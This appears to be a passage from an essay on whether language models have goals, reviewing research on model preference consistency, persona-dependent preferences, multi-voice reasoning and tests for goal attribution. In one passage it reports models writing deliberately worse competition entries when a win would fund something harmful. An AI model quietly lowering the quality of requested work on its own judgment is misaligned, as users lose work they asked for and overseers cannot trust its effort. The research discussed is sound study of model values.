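Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between them two at a time. Then they looked for a set of scores for the outcomes that would reproduce each model's choices.

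Their method gives every outcome an average score and a variance, which allows for some inconsistency in the model's choices. The chance that the model picks one outcome over another depends on the difference between their averages, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. If the parrot averages 1 and the property right 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the method predicts that the model will pick the parrot about 84% of the time.

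No set of scores can fit choices that go in a circle, as the votes of hunger, rest and curiosity did. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options produced a circle, and a single set of scores fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest score just over 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems.

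Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to treat one life in Japan as worth about ten in the United States. But when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o similar questions about 11 countries and allowed it to answer "No preference", it gave that answer for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, it favoured some countries again. They concluded that the answers depend largely on how researchers ask the questions.

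A neutral answer isn't decisive either. People with prejudices often say they have none, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked directly. Models also differ in how steady they are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes 30 models that chose between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely changed.

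### Whether the ranking affects anything else

A better test is whether the ranking predicts another kind of behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how seven models ranked various outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Then they asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. Each request described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

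If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, they might have written better entries to get them. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake, and preferred the one written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models were able to write better, since quality rose in 25 of the 28 combinations when the researchers stressed how important it was to do well. The stakes also had some effect. The models wrote worse when a win would fund something harmful, and those entries won 40.5% of comparisons against entries for a competition that mentioned no sponsor.

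So the description "it wants more lives saved in this country than in that one" predicted the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but not how hard they worked. A defender could reply that the preferences may be real without influencing effort, just as a good surgeon likes some patients more than others but operates equally well on all of them. Zhou and Ackerman report that, in a study by Slama and colleagues, models' preferences did predict what donation advice they gave and which requests they refused. A model's ranking may therefore be a goal in some activities and have no effect in others.

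### Several voices in one answer

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and it can read like an argument among several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, collected the reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems and had another language model identify the voices. It identified seven in the reasoning for one task, which was to rewrite a sentence about hatred and fire. One voice proposed more creative wordings, and another objected when a wording added ideas that weren't in the original.

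These voices may not be separate in any deeper sense. Kim and colleagues checked their judge on transcripts of human debates, and it matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that the judge can distinguish a group from one person arguing with herself.

The researchers also experimented with an internal feature of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The feature becomes active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as with "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it fell to 23.8% when they pushed the feature in the opposite direction. With the feature stronger, the model changed perspective and disagreed with itself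 more often, but it also checked its work more, which may explain part of the gain.

This experiment made the whole discussion livelier without adding or removing a particular voice, so it can't show that any voice has an aim of its own. It would be more informative to suppress only the voice that preserves the original meaning and see whether new ideas then appeared in the sentence.

Even if the voices are real parts, they disagree mostly about how to reach an answer, as the scout bees disagreed about where to live. So "the model wants the right answer" can be true even when the voices argue. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers in the right format, and the models began to question themselves and change perspective more often. The training rewarded the whole model's answers, so we needn't suppose that one voice held the goal and imposed it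 on the rest.

### Network, character or conversation

When someone says that a language model has a goal, "the model" could mean the network (the fixed set of numbers that training produced), the character that the network presents, or a single conversation with its own history.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a chatbot's goals belong to a character. On their view, a network learns from its initial training text to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Talking to a chatbot is then roughly like talking to a character in a story, and the network is more like the story's author or an actor. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want the crown of Scotland, so we shouldn't attribute the Assistant's goals to the network without further evidence.

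On a rival view, a single underlying agent plays all the characters, as an actor plays different roles. An actor's own aims might show in every role, for example if she always moved towards the middle of the stage. Likewise, if the network has a goal of its own, it should show up as a common bias in characters that otherwise want different things.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a bias. They asked two models to choose between pairs of tasks and found a pattern of activity inside each model that predicted its choices. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, they strengthened this pattern for one task and weakened it for the other. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task they had strengthened the pattern for.

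They had found the pattern while the model was answering as the Assistant. They then had the model play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (−0.15). The same pattern predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. That is weak, but it should have been negative if the pattern had only tracked what the Assistant likes. Changing the pattern also controlled the choices of all six characters they tried it on.

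The pattern seems to represent something like "good, according to whoever is speaking". In that respect it is like the seven comparators, which would do the same job for any eight drives. The network provides the machinery for turning preferences into choices, but many of the preferences come from the character. The characters share only some of this machinery, since the match between them wasn't perfect. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that stayed the same across all the characters. That counts against a single agent behind them, although the study tested only a few characters and its method might miss a subtle bias.

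In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks they are virtual entities, distinct from the network and the hardware it runs on, and that each is bound to the memory of a particular conversation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that supports him for at least some goals. Researchers started three copies of the same model and told each to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, without telling it about the others. The copies shared a network and presumably the same Assistant character, but their goals were incompatible. Those goals came from the instructions in their three separate histories, so nothing the copies shared can explain what each was trying to do.

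Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of these interactions and leaving out experience. That would be a serious omission in a theory of what, if anything, it's like to be a chatbot. It matters less for a theory of goals, since we can ask what a system is steering towards without settling whether it feels anything.

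The three views conflict only if all of a system's goals must belong to the same thing. Rewriting software in a certain language can be the goal of one conversation, while being helpful is a goal of the Assistant across millions of conversations. A goal of the network would have to persist even when the network is generating a villain's words.

### What would count as evidence

We can test a claim that a system wants X by changing something and seeing whether the system still pursues X.

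| Change | Evidence that the system wants X | Evidence that it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace some parts with different ones that do the same jobs | It still brings about X | The result changes with the parts |
| Block the usual route to X | It finds another route | It stops, or keeps trying the blocked one |
| Reword the choice or allow a neutral answer | It still favours X | The preference disappears |
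| Make X depend on an unrelated task | It does that task differently | X makes no difference |

None of these tests is decisive. A system might want X but fail to find another route because it isn't clever enough. It might also fail to act on what it knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an agent in a simple grid that sometimes correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The preferences researchers inferred from some of its moves predicted only 45.2% of its other moves, even when they took the preferences from the moment just before it acted.

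We learn little from replacing parts if the new parts are too similar to the old ones. Nine copies of one model are likely to share its biases, so swapping one copy for another is like checking a biased comparator against a second with the same bias. A better test would use a different model in some of the seats. Srinivasan and colleagues came close to this when they changed the model in all nine seats at once, and the effect of working as a team changed a great deal.

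Researchers should test a coordinator separately, by changing only its aim. If the team's results follow the new aim, the coordinator's goal helps to explain what the team does, as the arbiter's goal did when the arbiter chose the order of votes. If the team keeps pursuing X, its goal comes from something else, such as a list of priorities that every agent has read.

Similar changes can show what a language model's goal depends on. Suppose an assistant is trying to book a table for Thursday. If the restaurant is full and it tries another, its goal is better described as booking a table than as contacting that restaurant. If the company then replaces the network but keeps the conversation, and the assistant goes on looking for a table, the goal didn't depend on that particular network. If the assistant stops looking when someone deletes the conversation, the goal depended on the conversation.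 It may still be as polite to the next customer, because its politeness didn't depend on that conversation.
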